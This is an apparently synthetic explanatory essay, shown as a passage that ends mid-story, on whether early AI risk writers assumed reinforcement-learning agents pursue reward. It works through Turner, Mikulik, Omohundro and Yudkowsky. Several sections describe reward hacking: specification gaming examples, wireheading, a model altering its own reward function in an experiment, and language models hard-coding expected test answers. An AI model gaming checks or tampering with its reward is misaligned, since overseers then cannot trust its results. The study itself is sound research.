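# Whether early AI risk thinkers assumed that trained agents would maximize reward

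## Reward, utility functions and learned goals

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. The software acts, the training setup scores the result with a number called reward, and an algorithm adjusts the software so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play board games, simulated robots that walk and, more recently, chatbots.

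People who study AI risk disagree about what a system trained this way will pursue. It might pursue reward itself, which would give it a reason to seize control of whatever produces the reward. It might instead pursue something that was correlated with reward during training, or have no particular goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that such systems do not generally come to pursue reward, and that many people had expected them to. Others replied that few had made this mistake.

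The dispute over what early AI risk thinkers assumed is partly about history, and it is hard to follow without clear definitions. Writers often use "reward", "utility" and "goal" interchangeably, and a sentence like "the agent maximizes reward" can accurately describe how an agent was trained even if the agent does not pursue reward as its goal.

### Scores and rankings

An agent is anything that acts in an environment, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A simple policy might be a table that lists an action for each situation. In current systems, the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Most policies assign a probability to each action, such as 0.7 to turning left and 0.3 to turning right, and training changes these probabilities.

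Reward is a number that the setup assigns to what the agent does. A person can supply it by pressing a button, or a program can compute it from the state of a game. After the agent acts, the learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy. The total reward over one run of the task is called the return.

A loss function is an error measure that training reduces by adjusting the system. A model learning to predict text, for instance, has a high loss when it gives a low probability to the word that comes next. Programmers routinely convert reward into loss. The sample code in OpenAI's *Extra Material*, written to teach reinforcement learning, multiplies the logarithm of each action's probability by the return that followed, averages the products and negates the result. Lowering that "loss" raises expected reward. "Training target" is the general term for whatever a training process scores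 and selects for, such as reward or low loss.

A utility function, by contrast, comes from decision theory. It ranks outcomes by how good they are for an agent, and the agent uses the ranking to choose what to do. It usually assigns each outcome a number so that the agent can weigh risks. If a clean room counts for 1 and a dirty one for 0, the agent will choose a plan it thinks has an 80 percent chance of getting the room clean over one it thinks has a 60 percent chance. In decision theory, one can take the ranking as given without explaining where it came from.

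Utility influences a choice before the agent makes it, while reward comes afterwards and changes later choices. A utility function can rank outcomes by how much reward they contain, but it can also rank them by how clean the floors are or how many paperclips exist. The claim that an advanced AI will maximize a utility function is therefore not, by itself, a claim about reward.

### One update, worked through

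The standard way of training a network policy on reward is the policy gradient. Write θ for the weights, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, R for the return, and J for the return that the policy earns on average. The direction in which to move the weights is then

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R ]

where E is the average over runs that the policy itself generates, and the sum goes over the steps of a run. For each action the agent took, the algorithm finds the change in the weights that would make that action more probable, and scales the change by the return. The logarithm has the effect of dividing by the action's probability. Without that correction, actions the agent already takes often would gain ground simply by turning up often.

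The smallest case has one situation and two actions. A robot in front of a piece of trash can bin it or leave it. The policy stores a preference H for each action. The softmax rule turns these preferences into probabilities by dividing e^H for each action by the sum of e^H over both actions. Both preferences start at 0, so each action starts with probability 0.50.

For a policy of this kind the gradient simplifies, as the lecture slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) derive step by step. The preference for the chosen action rises by the learning rate times the reward times (1 − π), where π is that action's probability. The preference for the other action falls by the learning rate times the reward times the other action's own probability. (The slides also subtract a running average from the reward, which steadies learning; the example leaves that out.) Let the learning rate be 0.1, and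 let the robot bin the trash and earn a reward of 1:

- preference for binning: 0 + 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.05
- preference for leaving: 0 − 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.05
- new probability of binning: e^0.05 / (e^0.05 + e^−0.05) ≈ 0.525

A second rewarded success raises the probability to about 0.549. If the robot leaves the trash and earns 0, the probability doesn't change. Over many rounds, the probability of binning the trash, the action that earns the most reward, climbs towards 1. Both sides of the dispute can accept that reinforcement learning maximizes reward in this sense.

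Suppose two robots bin the trash for different reasons. One chooses to do so through an internal calculation aimed at getting trash into the bin, the other through a calculation that includes a prediction that binning will bring reward. Both give binning a probability of 0.5, and both receive a reward of 1 for doing it. The updates are +0.05 and −0.05 for each robot, because they depend only on the probabilities, the reward and the learning rate, not on why the robot binned the trash.

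This is a little more complicated in a neural network, where the preferences are the output of a long calculation and the algorithm changes the weights behind them. How much each weight changes depends on how the network computed its answer, so the two robots would undergo different internal changes even though the same reward scales both. Turner suggests that updates build most easily on concepts and lines of reasoning that a network already has. If so, training would tend to entrench whichever aim was already producing the rewarded action. That is a conjecture about networks and does not follow from the formula. The formula does imply that reward favours neither robot as long as both bin the trash equally often.

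The preferences in the example don't predict anything, and adding 1000 to both would not change the robot's behaviour. Some other reinforcement learning methods estimate the future reward that each action will bring and pick the action with the highest estimate. Model-based methods plan with a learned model of the world, which may include a model of reward. In those systems, the step from "trained on reward" to "chooses by expected reward" is much shorter. Turner added a note to his essay in 2023 saying that it addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which learn which actions to repeat and don't plan with such a model.

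### What training pushes up and what the policy aims at

"What does the agent optimize?" can refer either to the quantity that the training algorithm is meant to increase, which in reinforcement learning is expected reward, or to what the trained policy steers towards when it chooses. If the policy steers towards anything, that is its learned goal.

Vladimir Mikulik's essay *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) puts this as the difference between a thing that is optimized and a thing that is optimizing. Engineers can optimize a bottle cap very heavily for some purpose, and the cap still pursues nothing. A trained policy could resemble the cap and consist of habits with no goal behind them. It could also have a goal, and the goal need not match what training scored. (Mikulik had just co-written the report that named these two things the base objective and the mesa-objective.)

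His example is an agent that learns to solve mazes. It gets reward for reaching the exit door, which is red in every training maze. The researchers then freeze the policy and move the agent to new mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. The agent may still go to the door, it may get lost and bump into walls, or it may competently and consistently go to a red object instead. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would have earned identical rewards in training, so the researchers cannot tell from the rewards which one training produced. They have to observe the policy in mazes where the door and the red objects are in different places, or examine its internal computation.

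Mikulik also argues more directly that reward cannot be a policy's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. A policy makes each decision without access to the reward for it, and the algorithm uses reward only between decisions, to adjust the policy. This premise about timing holds for standard setups, but the conclusion seems too strong. People work for a reputation after their death, which they will never observe, and a policy that had learned enough about its own training could represent reward as a future event and act to bring it about. The argument does support the more modest claim that using reward in training does not by itself make it the policy's goal. Whether a given agent has come to pursue reward therefore has to be investigated and cannot be settled by a definition of reinforcement learning.

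The word "utility" in the essay's title can mislead readers. Mikulik uses it loosely to mean whatever goal a system pursues, and he says he does not suggest treating every such agent as a maximizer of expected utility. Other writers often use the word in its strict decision-theoretic sense.

### A trash robot with a reward button

A test for reward-seeking needs a situation in which getting reward and doing the task require different actions. One could be built from Turner's example, in which a person trains a robot by pressing a button that delivers reward each time the robot puts trash in the bin. During training, the binned trash, the button press and the reward always occur together, so the robot's good performance is consistent with a goal concerning any of the three, or with mere habit.

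Suppose the robot can now reach the button. It can press the button, which brings reward but leaves the trash on the floor, or put the trash in the bin while the button is disabled, which clears the floor but brings no reward. A reward maximizer reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. This is Turner's definition (his term is "reward optimizer"), and it concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent can satisfy it without explicitly representing reward internally.

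Wireheading means getting reward by controlling the reward signal instead of doing the task. A reward maximizer will wirehead when it has the chance, but an AI's interest in its reward button doesn't prove that it is a reward maximizer. A robot that is trying things out may press the button by accident. In a footnote, Turner also quotes the researcher Quintin Pope's suggestion that an AI might want control of the button only to make sure that nobody uses it to change the AI's values. A robot that cares about trash could guard the button for that reason and never press it for the reward.

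Specification gaming is the concept people most often confuse with reward maximization. It means scoring well by a solution the designers did not intend, whatever the system's motive. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drew on a collection of around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. In another, an agent steering a boat in a racing game got reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled through the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

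The boat's circling doesn't show that it sought reward apart from the task, because training rewarded it for hitting green blocks, not for doing what its designers had in mind. A policy would circle if it steered towards the blocks, if it steered towards the score, or if it had no goal and was just a well-drilled habit. To tell these apart, someone would have to offer the agent a choice between blocks that no longer score and a score that rises without any blocks to hit. The definition of a reward maximizer can only distinguish between these policies if "the task" means whatever earned reward during training, including any flaws in what was rewarded.

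The trash robot shows the same thing if a sensor that counts objects falling into the bin replaces the person at the button. A robot could then score well by emptying the bin onto the floor and filling it again. Three possible learned goals would look alike in ordinary training and differ later:

| What the robot steers towards | Ordinary training | It discovers that it can empty and refill the bin | It must choose between reward without binning and binning without reward |
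|---|---|---|---|
| A clean floor | Bins the trash | Leaves the full bin alone | Bins the trash |
| Objects falling into the bin | Bins the trash | Empties and refills it | Bins the trash |
| Reward | Bins the trash | Empties and refills it | Takes the reward |

The robot in the middle row games its specification and is not a reward maximizer.

The literature varies on whether specification gaming includes wireheading. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering with the reward as a form of specification gaming, which makes wireheading a special case of it. Their extreme example is a very advanced system that hijacks its own computer and sets its reward to a high value. This broad definition is reasonable for engineers who want a catalogue of ways a task can go wrong, but it means that a long list of gamed specifications is weak evidence that any system on the list was pursuing reward.

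### The period and the question

The early writers discussed here published on AI risk from roughly 2000 to 2016, and include the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Much of their discussion was about hypothetical agents, at a time when nobody knew what kind of training, if any, would produce advanced AI. The explicit distinction between what training increases and what a policy aims for came mostly between 2019 and 2022. Mikulik's essay appeared near the start of that period and Turner's at the end.

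The question is whether people writing about AI risk between about 2000 and 2016 believed that an agent trained on reward would, once it was capable enough, reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Only claims about what the trained agent would choose can settle this. A statement that agents "maximize reward" proves little, since it is correct as a description of the algorithm. It would also be unfair to require the vocabulary of 2019, because a writer in 2005 could easily have understood the distinction without having words for it.

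## The charge that early thinkers assumed reward maximization

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* was mainly about machine learning, and his complaint about other people took up only a small part of it. One of his two claims was that deep reinforcement learning agents, meaning those whose policy is a large neural network, will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". He did expect generally intelligent agents to care about reward as a weaker, secondary value.

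Turner's other claim is that reward, unlike a utility function, does not rank outcomes. It changes the network, and in his view engineers should choose it for the changes it makes. In a later post, *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* (2023), he gave the example of a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs and begins by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer does this to move the dog towards standing, not because he or she values lifted paws in themselves.

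Someone could accept one claim and reject the other. For example, they might agree that reward is only a tool for changing networks, but still expect it to produce agents that pursue reward.

### Whom Turner accused

In his 2022 essay, Turner accused "many people" of expecting very capable learned policies to be reward maximizers. In a footnote, he included Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". He added that most practitioners treat reward as a measure of how good each situation and action is. He noted one prominent exception, reward shaping, in which engineers add rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning.

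Turner's appendix quotes two of the top search results for "reinforcement learning". One of them, a survey of the field, describes the agent's task as finding a policy that earns as much reinforcement as possible over the long run. The researcher Steven Byrnes had already remarked that even experts sometimes talk sloppily, as if such agents planned to maximize future reward. Turner thought that in many cases people actually believed this, falsely, and weren't just talking sloppily. His strongest example was himself, since he had written his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning "and I still believed it".

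The quotations are weak evidence of what anyone believed. Someone who meant only that the algorithm searches for high-reward policies could correctly have written the survey's sentence. One commenter was surprised by the accusation against the field but granted that Turner's few examples pointed that way. The commenter guessed that the explanation was a mix of loose language and real mistakes, which seems about right. Turner's testimony about himself is better evidence, but it covers only one person, and he also reported meeting several alignment researchers who already understood the point. He did not accuse any early AI risk writer by name in the essay.

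### How the charge reached Yudkowsky and Bostrom

That changed in January 2023, when Turner replied to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", an influential 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. Turner wrote that it seemed to him that Yudkowsky "does not deeply understand" that reward is not the optimization target. He based this on passages that treat reward and sensory data as the most that current methods could align an AI to. The word "deeply" matters because Turner's post also quotes Yudkowsky's statement that evolution trained humans on genetic fitness without making them pursue it, so Turner can hardly have meant that Yudkowsky was unaware of the distinction.

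In the same post, Turner objected to a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an early book-length treatment of AI risk. The passage dismisses reinforcement learning because it typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximize reward. Turner wanted new researchers to be warned about this before they read the book. In March 2024, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he called the passage "nonsense" and wrote that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. Whether the passage is that wrong depends on which algorithms Bostrom had in mind.

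In his 2024 post, Turner also guesses how the error spread. In his account, control theorists in the 1950s reasonably talked about minimizing cost in their own problems, reinforcement learning researchers were saying by the 1990s that the point was to maximize reward, and Bostrom repeated the phrase in 2014. For the 1990s step, Turner cites Michael Littman, who wrote in 1996 that the purpose of an agent's actions is to maximize reward. Turner gives no evidence that Bostrom merely repeated the phrase rather than having his own reasons for it. He estimated that early errors like this one wasted tens of thousands of researcher-hours, including thousands of his own spent proving theorems about power-seeking.

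The charge took its broadest form in December 2025. People had been asking Turner whether language models that cheat on tests, for example by hard-coding the expected answers, had proved him wrong. He replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that such cheating is specification gaming, which his essay was not about. He said he had written the essay because prominent thinkers in 2022 were confidently forecasting doom from reward optimization and seemed to assume that it would happen "by the definition of RL". He named Yudkowsky's list and, elsewhere in the post, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He also now counted a third claim in the essay, that reward is not by definition the agent's target, and said he should have stated it separately at the time.

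Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He argued then that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before an agent knew anything about reward, but he withdrew that argument because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still expects that ordinary training will not produce reward optimization spontaneously. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although he grants that nobody knows how to test reliably for reward-seeking that involves no tampering.

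So between 2022 and 2025, the accusation against people became more definite, while the claim about machines became less definite. Of the texts targeted, Yudkowsky's list dates from 2022, well after the early period, and Bostrom's book is the only early text on AI risk that Turner accuses outright.

### Loosemore's earlier version

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, made a related accusation years before Turner. His 2014 paper "The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip" criticized several thought experiments about AI risk and claimed that the people who endorsed them were assuming a certain kind of AI architecture. Kaj Sotala, one of those people, recalled in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) that he had not understood the paper at first, partly because he knew that he and the others were not assuming this. After long discussions, he decided that Loosemore had an important point.

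Loosemore returned to the subject in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong around 2016 (he counts nearly 80 years since a book published in 1938). He wrote that the worst assumption behind the horror stories about AI was that reinforcement learning would control a whole AI rather than small circuits within it. He thought this was impossible and estimated that learning to cook a meal this way would take all the computing power in the local galactic cluster.

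His one written example came from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, who had described a future learner that tampers with its own reward sensor. The rest of his case came from conversations. Whenever he proposed an easy fix for a scenario, such as a top-level goal that limits how far an AI may pursue power as a means to other things, the scenario's defenders replied that the AI might develop through reinforcement learning, with no programmer to write in the goal. He called this reply "utterly universal".

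A commenter with the username gjm checked several texts and reported that neither Karnofsky's post nor the mission statement and technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, assumed that dangerous AIs would be reinforcement learners. gjm also reported that the passages indexed under reinforcement learning in *Superintelligence* treated it, at most, as one possible element of an AI, and that a search of LessWrong found nothing stronger. Loosemore answered that gjm could pick any scenario, since all of them made the assumption "when push comes to shove". That reply is hard to test because it relies on private conversations instead of published texts.

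Another participant answered Turner's charge most directly, writing that the argument for AI risk does not depend on an architecture and that reinforcement learners appear in it "as an illustrative example instead of as a foundation". Five years earlier the arguments had mostly been about utility maximizers. The commenter also tried to show that any system with preferences can have the same problem. In the examples given, a utility maximizer might write ever larger numbers into the memory location that stores its utility, and a system run by the votes of many subagents might create new voters who strongly favor the plan of creating more voters. The commenter's solution is to give a system preferences about the world rather than about its internal record of the world. A utility maximizer that ranks worlds by how clean the floors are has no reason to edit its memory, so the memory example applies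 only to badly specified preferences.

Loosemore and Turner made different criticisms, which explains how gjm and Turner could read the same book and reach opposite verdicts. Loosemore claimed that risk writers assumed advanced AI would be a reinforcement learner, and gjm found no such assumption in *Superintelligence*. Turner objects to what the book claims a reinforcement learner would be like if someone built one, and a writer can get that wrong without assuming that advanced AI will be a reinforcement learner.

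The thread contains some evidence for Turner, though not where Loosemore looked for it. Loosemore accepted that an AI built on crude reinforcement learning might rewire its sensors to raise its reward. One of his opponents described reinforcement learning as a simple loop in which the system predicts which action leads to the highest reward and takes it. That describes some algorithms, but not policy gradient methods. So at least two people on opposite sides of the argument assumed that a reinforcement learner chooses actions based on reward.

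### Five readings of "the agent maximizes reward"

A writer who connects reinforcement learning with maximizing reward may mean any of five things, and much of the confusion comes from treating them as a single claim. The example sentences are invented and use the trash robot and its reward button.

- **Definition.** Pursuing reward is part of what it means to be a reinforcement learner. "The robot is a reinforcement learner, so what it wants is button presses."
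- **Prediction.** Training will in fact tend to produce agents that pursue reward. "With enough training, the robot will come to care about the button more than the trash."
- **Idealization.** A perfect learner, with unlimited computation or experience, would maximize reward. "In the limit, the optimal robot takes over the button."
- **Condition.** The writer works out what would follow if an agent pursued reward, without claiming that it will. "If the robot cared only about reward, it would stop anyone from disconnecting the button."
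- **Shorthand.** The phrase describes what training selects for and leaves the agent's motives open. "The robot maximizes reward, so it will find any flaw in how we count trash."

Turner's critique refutes the claim that agents trained by reinforcement learning want reward by definition, since the policy gradient update works whatever the agent's motive. A designer can still build an agent that plans explicitly for reward, but that agent would want reward because of its design.

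The critique weakens the prediction without refuting it. One argument for the prediction is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answered that training selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal. He added that an agent that already cares about trash has a reason not to press the button, because pressing it would train the agent to care about something else. In the comments, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to perform better if it chooses actions it expects to lead to reward than if it tries to do the task. Over time, training should therefore favour systems that choose actions for their expected reward.

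The dispute depends on whether reward and the task ever diverge during training. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the same discussion that with human raters they nearly always do, at least slightly, so an AI can usually gain a little by working out which answer the rater will score highest. If the task is defined as whatever earned reward, including through flaws in the scoring, some of that advantage disappears, but an agent that models the scoring process directly may still learn new flaws faster. A commenter in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) separately objected that a method that does no planning itself can train a network that contains a planner, and this inner planner might optimize reward. These objections make the prediction arguable but not true by default, so a writer who asserts it should argue for it.

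Turner accepts the mathematics of the idealization but denies that it applies to real training. His example is value iteration, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to the ones that lead to it. Suppose that value shrinks by a tenth with each step and that pressing the button gives a reward of 100. The button is then worth 90 from one step away, 81 from two and about 73 from three, far more than a reward of 1 for putting trash in a bin. After enough passes, the best policy heads for the button from anywhere nearby. In Turner's version, the agent sets off for the other side of the world to get a rewarding drug. This result is guaranteed only if the method covers every situation, and a real robot that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. Turner also agrees that AIXI, a mathematical model of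 an agent with unlimited computation that explicitly maximizes reward, would wirehead, but he sees no reason to think that real training approaches it.

The charge does not undermine conditional claims about what a reward maximizer would do. Those are worth examining even if no one ever builds one, though they don't tell us how likely one is. Using reward maximization as shorthand is not a factual mistake either, but Turner objects that it leads readers, and eventually the writers themselves, to confuse what training selects for with what the agent wants.

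### How common was the mistake?

Richard Ngo, who had written a 2020 report on the safety of advanced AI, told Turner in the comments that fewer people had made the mistake than Turner expected, even within mainstream reinforcement learning, though he mentioned in passing that he had once made it himself. He also said that some of the essay's sentences seemed like a strawman of the standard view. In one, Turner wrote that reward does not "magically" spawn thoughts about reward (the word is now "automatically"). Ngo advised looking first for ways in which other people's statements were consistent with the insight, and he asked whether the essay led to any specific disagreement with the threat model of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written about how training could go wrong.

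Turner replied that he had considered whether most alignment researchers understood the point while "somehow reliably emitting statements" that suggested to him they did not, but he thought this unlikely. In his experience, people would tell him that the point was obvious or that they had come up with it themselves, and some would then keep making the errors it should have prevented. He had thought about going through Cotra's post for examples but decided against it, because he preferred to offer a new way of thinking rather than list other people's faults. This left Ngo's question unanswered, and the essay without the case-by-case evidence that could have supported "many people".

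Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk claimed that their 2019 paper on learned optimizers already contained Turner's point, but both supported part of his account. Hubinger agreed that many alignment researchers used to make the mistake, though he thought that most serious ones understood the distinction by 2022. Van Merwijk was still sometimes surprised to meet people who had read the paper and still believed in wireheading scenarios that he thought it had ruled out. A reviewer of Turner's essay objected to the idea that surely nobody thinks this way: "definitely some people do. I did." Such admissions are better evidence than accusations, because the people making them gain nothing by them. However, they come from people looking back from 2022 or later, and they don't show what Bostrom assumed or what Yudkowsky assumed in 2005.

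A later exchange between Turner and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, shows that a single sentence can be weak evidence of what its writer believed. Turner objected to a line in a blog post that Shah had co-written about five years earlier, which said that systems trained with reinforcement learning only optimize the features specified in the reward function. Shah agreed that this was not literally true but defended it as reasonable shorthand for something that was. He was confident that he had understood Turner's point by late 2021, when he was working on goal misgeneralization, the study of systems that competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations. For almost every example in that project, the team had to predict in advance a specific way in which the agent would pursue something other than reward.

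Turner accepted this. He said he was more convinced that Shah had understood the matter early than he was about nearly anyone else on the site, but he still thought the sentence would reliably mislead readers. Shah disagreed that it would mislead his intended audience, machine learning researchers. But he took Turner's worry more seriously than he had a year before, largely because he had watched Turner make the point to some of those researchers, and they had been slower to grasp it than Shah expected. After rereading Mikulik's 2019 essay, Turner conceded that at least some people had understood these points, though he noted that other experiences had lowered his estimate.

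### Not knowing a distinction and not applying it

By this stage the two sides had come close to agreeing on the facts. Many people could state the distinction when asked, but some of them still wrote and reasoned as though they could not. Turner concluded that these people had not really learned it. Van Merwijk suggested, less flatteringly, that people often fail to get an idea from someone else's account, work it out for themselves, and conclude that the earlier account lacked it. If Turner's readers kept making mistakes after reading him, then his explanation had also failed to teach them the distinction, and by his own standard a later reader could say that he had not understood it either.

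Better evidence would come from cases where the distinction changes the predicted behaviour. Shah's examples qualify, because a person who thought that trained agents pursue reward would have predicted the wrong behaviour. One could also describe the trash robot to a researcher, put the button within its reach, and ask what it will do and why. A researcher who answers "It will press the button, because it is a reinforcement learner" is treating the pursuit of reward as part of the definition of a reinforcement learner. One who answers "It will probably press the button, because agents that thought about reward did better in training" may be wrong, but understands that being trained with reward does not by itself imply pursuing it, and has an argument for why this agent would.

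Nobody can put such questions to a text from 2005 or 2014, so the historical question needs other evidence. Turner said he would consider his point less novel if someone found several comments from before his essay, by people he had not influenced, that clearly explained how reward shapes an agent's computations. Such a comment would show that its author knew the distinction, but not that the author applied it elsewhere. To learn that, one has to check whether the conclusions of particular arguments still follow if the agent pursues something other than reward. An argument that needs the premise that agents pursue reward, but never defends it, is equally weak whether its author was ignorant or careless. But to show that early thinkers were confused about what reinforcement learning does, one has to show that they were ignorant of the distinction, and a loose sentence from a writer who drew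 it elsewhere does not show that.

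## Writers who reasoned from utility functions

Defenders of the early writers usually reply that those writers discussed agents with utility functions and said little about reward. That is broadly true of Yudkowsky and of Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose 2008 paper on the "drives" of advanced AI became a standard reference. An agent whose utility function values the number of chess games it wins, or how well people are doing, has no reason to choose to get reward without completing the task.

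This reply doesn't specify where the utility function comes from. Programmers could write it, training could produce it, or a writer could leave the question open. A writer can make much the same mistake that Turner described without using the word "reward", by expecting training to produce the utility function and assuming it will match whatever training scored.

### Supergoals and the "wirehead fallacy"

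The earliest of these texts, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), is a design for a benevolent AI. The AI values some things, which Yudkowsky calls supergoals, for their own sake, and everything else for what it will probably lead to. In his example, taking a certain action is worth 14.81 more to the AI than not taking it, so an event with an 83 percent chance of leading to that action is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the AI later finds that the action is useless, the event loses its value too.

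In this design, a signal that reports success has no special standing. But Yudkowsky often heard the objection that any superintelligence would maximize its own pleasure, and a subtler version held that whichever piece of code registers success must become the system's real goal. He called this the wirehead fallacy and gave three answers:

- The thing that notices success could be an ordinary thought. It doesn't have to be a separate pleasure system like the human one.
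- If a success counter automatically replaced the goal, then the AI's belief about the counter should in turn replace the counter, and it is unclear where this would end.
- An AI that is choosing between futures judges them by the supergoals it has now. A future in which it feels enormous pleasure because its goal system has broken down looks to it like a disaster.

The second answer is weaker than it looks, because the process could stop at the counter. The third is a real argument, which Omohundro later made in more detail.

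Yudkowsky also wrote that pain, in its most basic form, is feedback that makes the thought behind a bad result less likely to recur. Pleasure arrives too late to affect the decision that produced it, though it often affects the next one. This account is close to what Turner wrote about reward 21 years later. Given this account, Yudkowsky probably did not think that learners pursue their feedback by definition. But he did believe that in humans the anticipation of pleasure works like a supergoal, so he accepted that at least one kind of mind had come to pursue something like reward.

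The AI would get its goals partly from design and partly from teaching. Programmers would build the goal system and then type in statements, which the AI would treat as evidence. Suppose the AI assigns a 10 percent probability to the idea that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects its programmers to say so nine times in ten if the idea is true, and once in ten thousand times if it is false. Reading the statement raises its estimate to 99.9 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to treat its supergoals as open to correction and not as "correct by definition", in the words of a later wiki summary of *Creating Friendly AI*. So he didn't assume that the AI would simply end up with whatever goal the programmers typed in, but he made a different large assumption, that they could build a machine that reads their statements as evidence of what they meant.

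Yudkowsky imagined a program that copies and randomly mutates a population of AIs, keeping those that play chess best. He did not expect these AIs to want to survive or reproduce, although people tended to assume they would because those are the rewards for winning. Even if the first AI wanted to reproduce and saw chess only as a means, he thought this desire would be reduced to a simple instinct for winning, since winning and reproducing would always go together in the tests. By analogy, selection would keep the trash robot's interest in binning trash and discard its interest in the button.

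That prediction is the opposite of reward maximization. Yudkowsky seems too confident that selection would produce exactly the goal "Win at chess". He also expected it to produce an instinct for protecting pawns, and enough such instincts might win games without any overall goal. He was more cautious about a superintelligence evolved this way. He thought it would probably be unfriendly, but he did not know what it would be.

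By 2006 Yudkowsky had abandoned the design. In an email of 12 June that year, he wrote that he could think of no positive proposal in it that he still considered correct, except perhaps a standard piece of mathematics. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

### Omohundro's argument about counterfeit utility

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, left open how an AI would get its goals. The paper is best known for his argument that advanced AI systems of almost any design will try to protect themselves and acquire resources. He also argued that almost all of them will protect their "utility measurement systems from corruption". He used the term "counterfeit utility" for a high reading on such a measurement system without the achievement it is supposed to measure.

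His example is a machine that values the number of chess games it will win, and keeps count of its wins in memory. It could raise the count by winning games or by editing its memory. The argument that it will not edit its memory goes as follows:

1. The machine's utility function assigns value to games won. The counter is only a record of them.
2. Before it acts, the machine predicts what each plan would lead to, including how an altered version of itself would behave.
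3. It predicts that a version of itself that edits the counter will have a high count and will win fewer games, because it will spend its time on the counter.
4. It evaluates that future with the utility function it has now, which looks at the games and ignores the reading.
5. The plan therefore comes out badly, and the machine rejects it. It also has a reason to guard the counter, because a false count could mislead it later.

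Suppose the machine expects 1,000 wins if it keeps playing. If it edits the counter, it expects no wins and a reading of one billion. It compares 1,000 wins with none, so the counter's reading doesn't affect its decision.

Omohundro saw that the argument depends on its first step. He asked why humans are vulnerable to drugs if a rational agent would refuse them. In answer, he described a second chess machine, which had evolved without access to its own internal workings. That machine might have come to value the counter itself, because a higher count had always meant more wins. It would then be rational for the machine to edit the counter once it could access its own memory.

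So the argument shows only that an advanced AI won't wirehead if it represents the world accurately and its utility function is about the world. An AI that valued the counter would protect its utility function just as carefully, and it would edit the counter because doing so would increase its utility.

Yudkowsky expected his evolved chess players to care about winning, while Omohundro allowed that his might care about the count. Selection by chess results can't show which guess is right, because the two machines would play equally well until one of them could reach the counter. Omohundro presented his case as a possibility and did not estimate its likelihood. In terms of the five readings, he made a conditional claim about machines that value a signal and gave a reason why selection might produce one. His contrast between the two machines shows that he understood more than the slogan "agents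 maximize reward."

Yudkowsky had discussed a real program with a related flaw in 2001. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, invented its own problem-solving rules and rated how much each was worth. One new rule quickly reached nearly the maximum rating of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. To prevent this, Lenat put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it. Yudkowsky thought this protection would work only for immature systems, and that a mature AI would recognize such a change as harmful to its goals. The rule presumably had no goals. It rose because the rating system favoured it, so it is an example of specification gaming.

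Yudkowsky repeated the point about present goals in his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He argued that being able to change its motives doesn't give an AI a motive to do so. He was answering an objection he often heard, that a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and so escape any goal its makers gave it. As an example, he said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently preferred that people not die. Like Omohundro's argument, this one explains why an agent would keep a goal but not how it got the goal.

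### Hibbard's proposal to train machines on happiness

The defence is harder to apply to a dispute in which both sides were discussing learning. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that intelligent machines should love all humans. He distrusted laws for robots because a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes in them. He wanted to give machines emotions, by which he meant values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more powerful ones, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it.

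Yudkowsky first made this objection without naming Hibbard. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he wrote that an AI trained to make humans smile "may acquire a utility function" that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The wording matters to the historical question because the AI gets its utility function from training, and the function differs from what its trainers wanted.

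He raised this objection against Hibbard in the draft of his 2008 chapter, asking whether Hibbard's machine, given enough power, would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard read the draft in June 2006, and the two argued about it by email for ten days.

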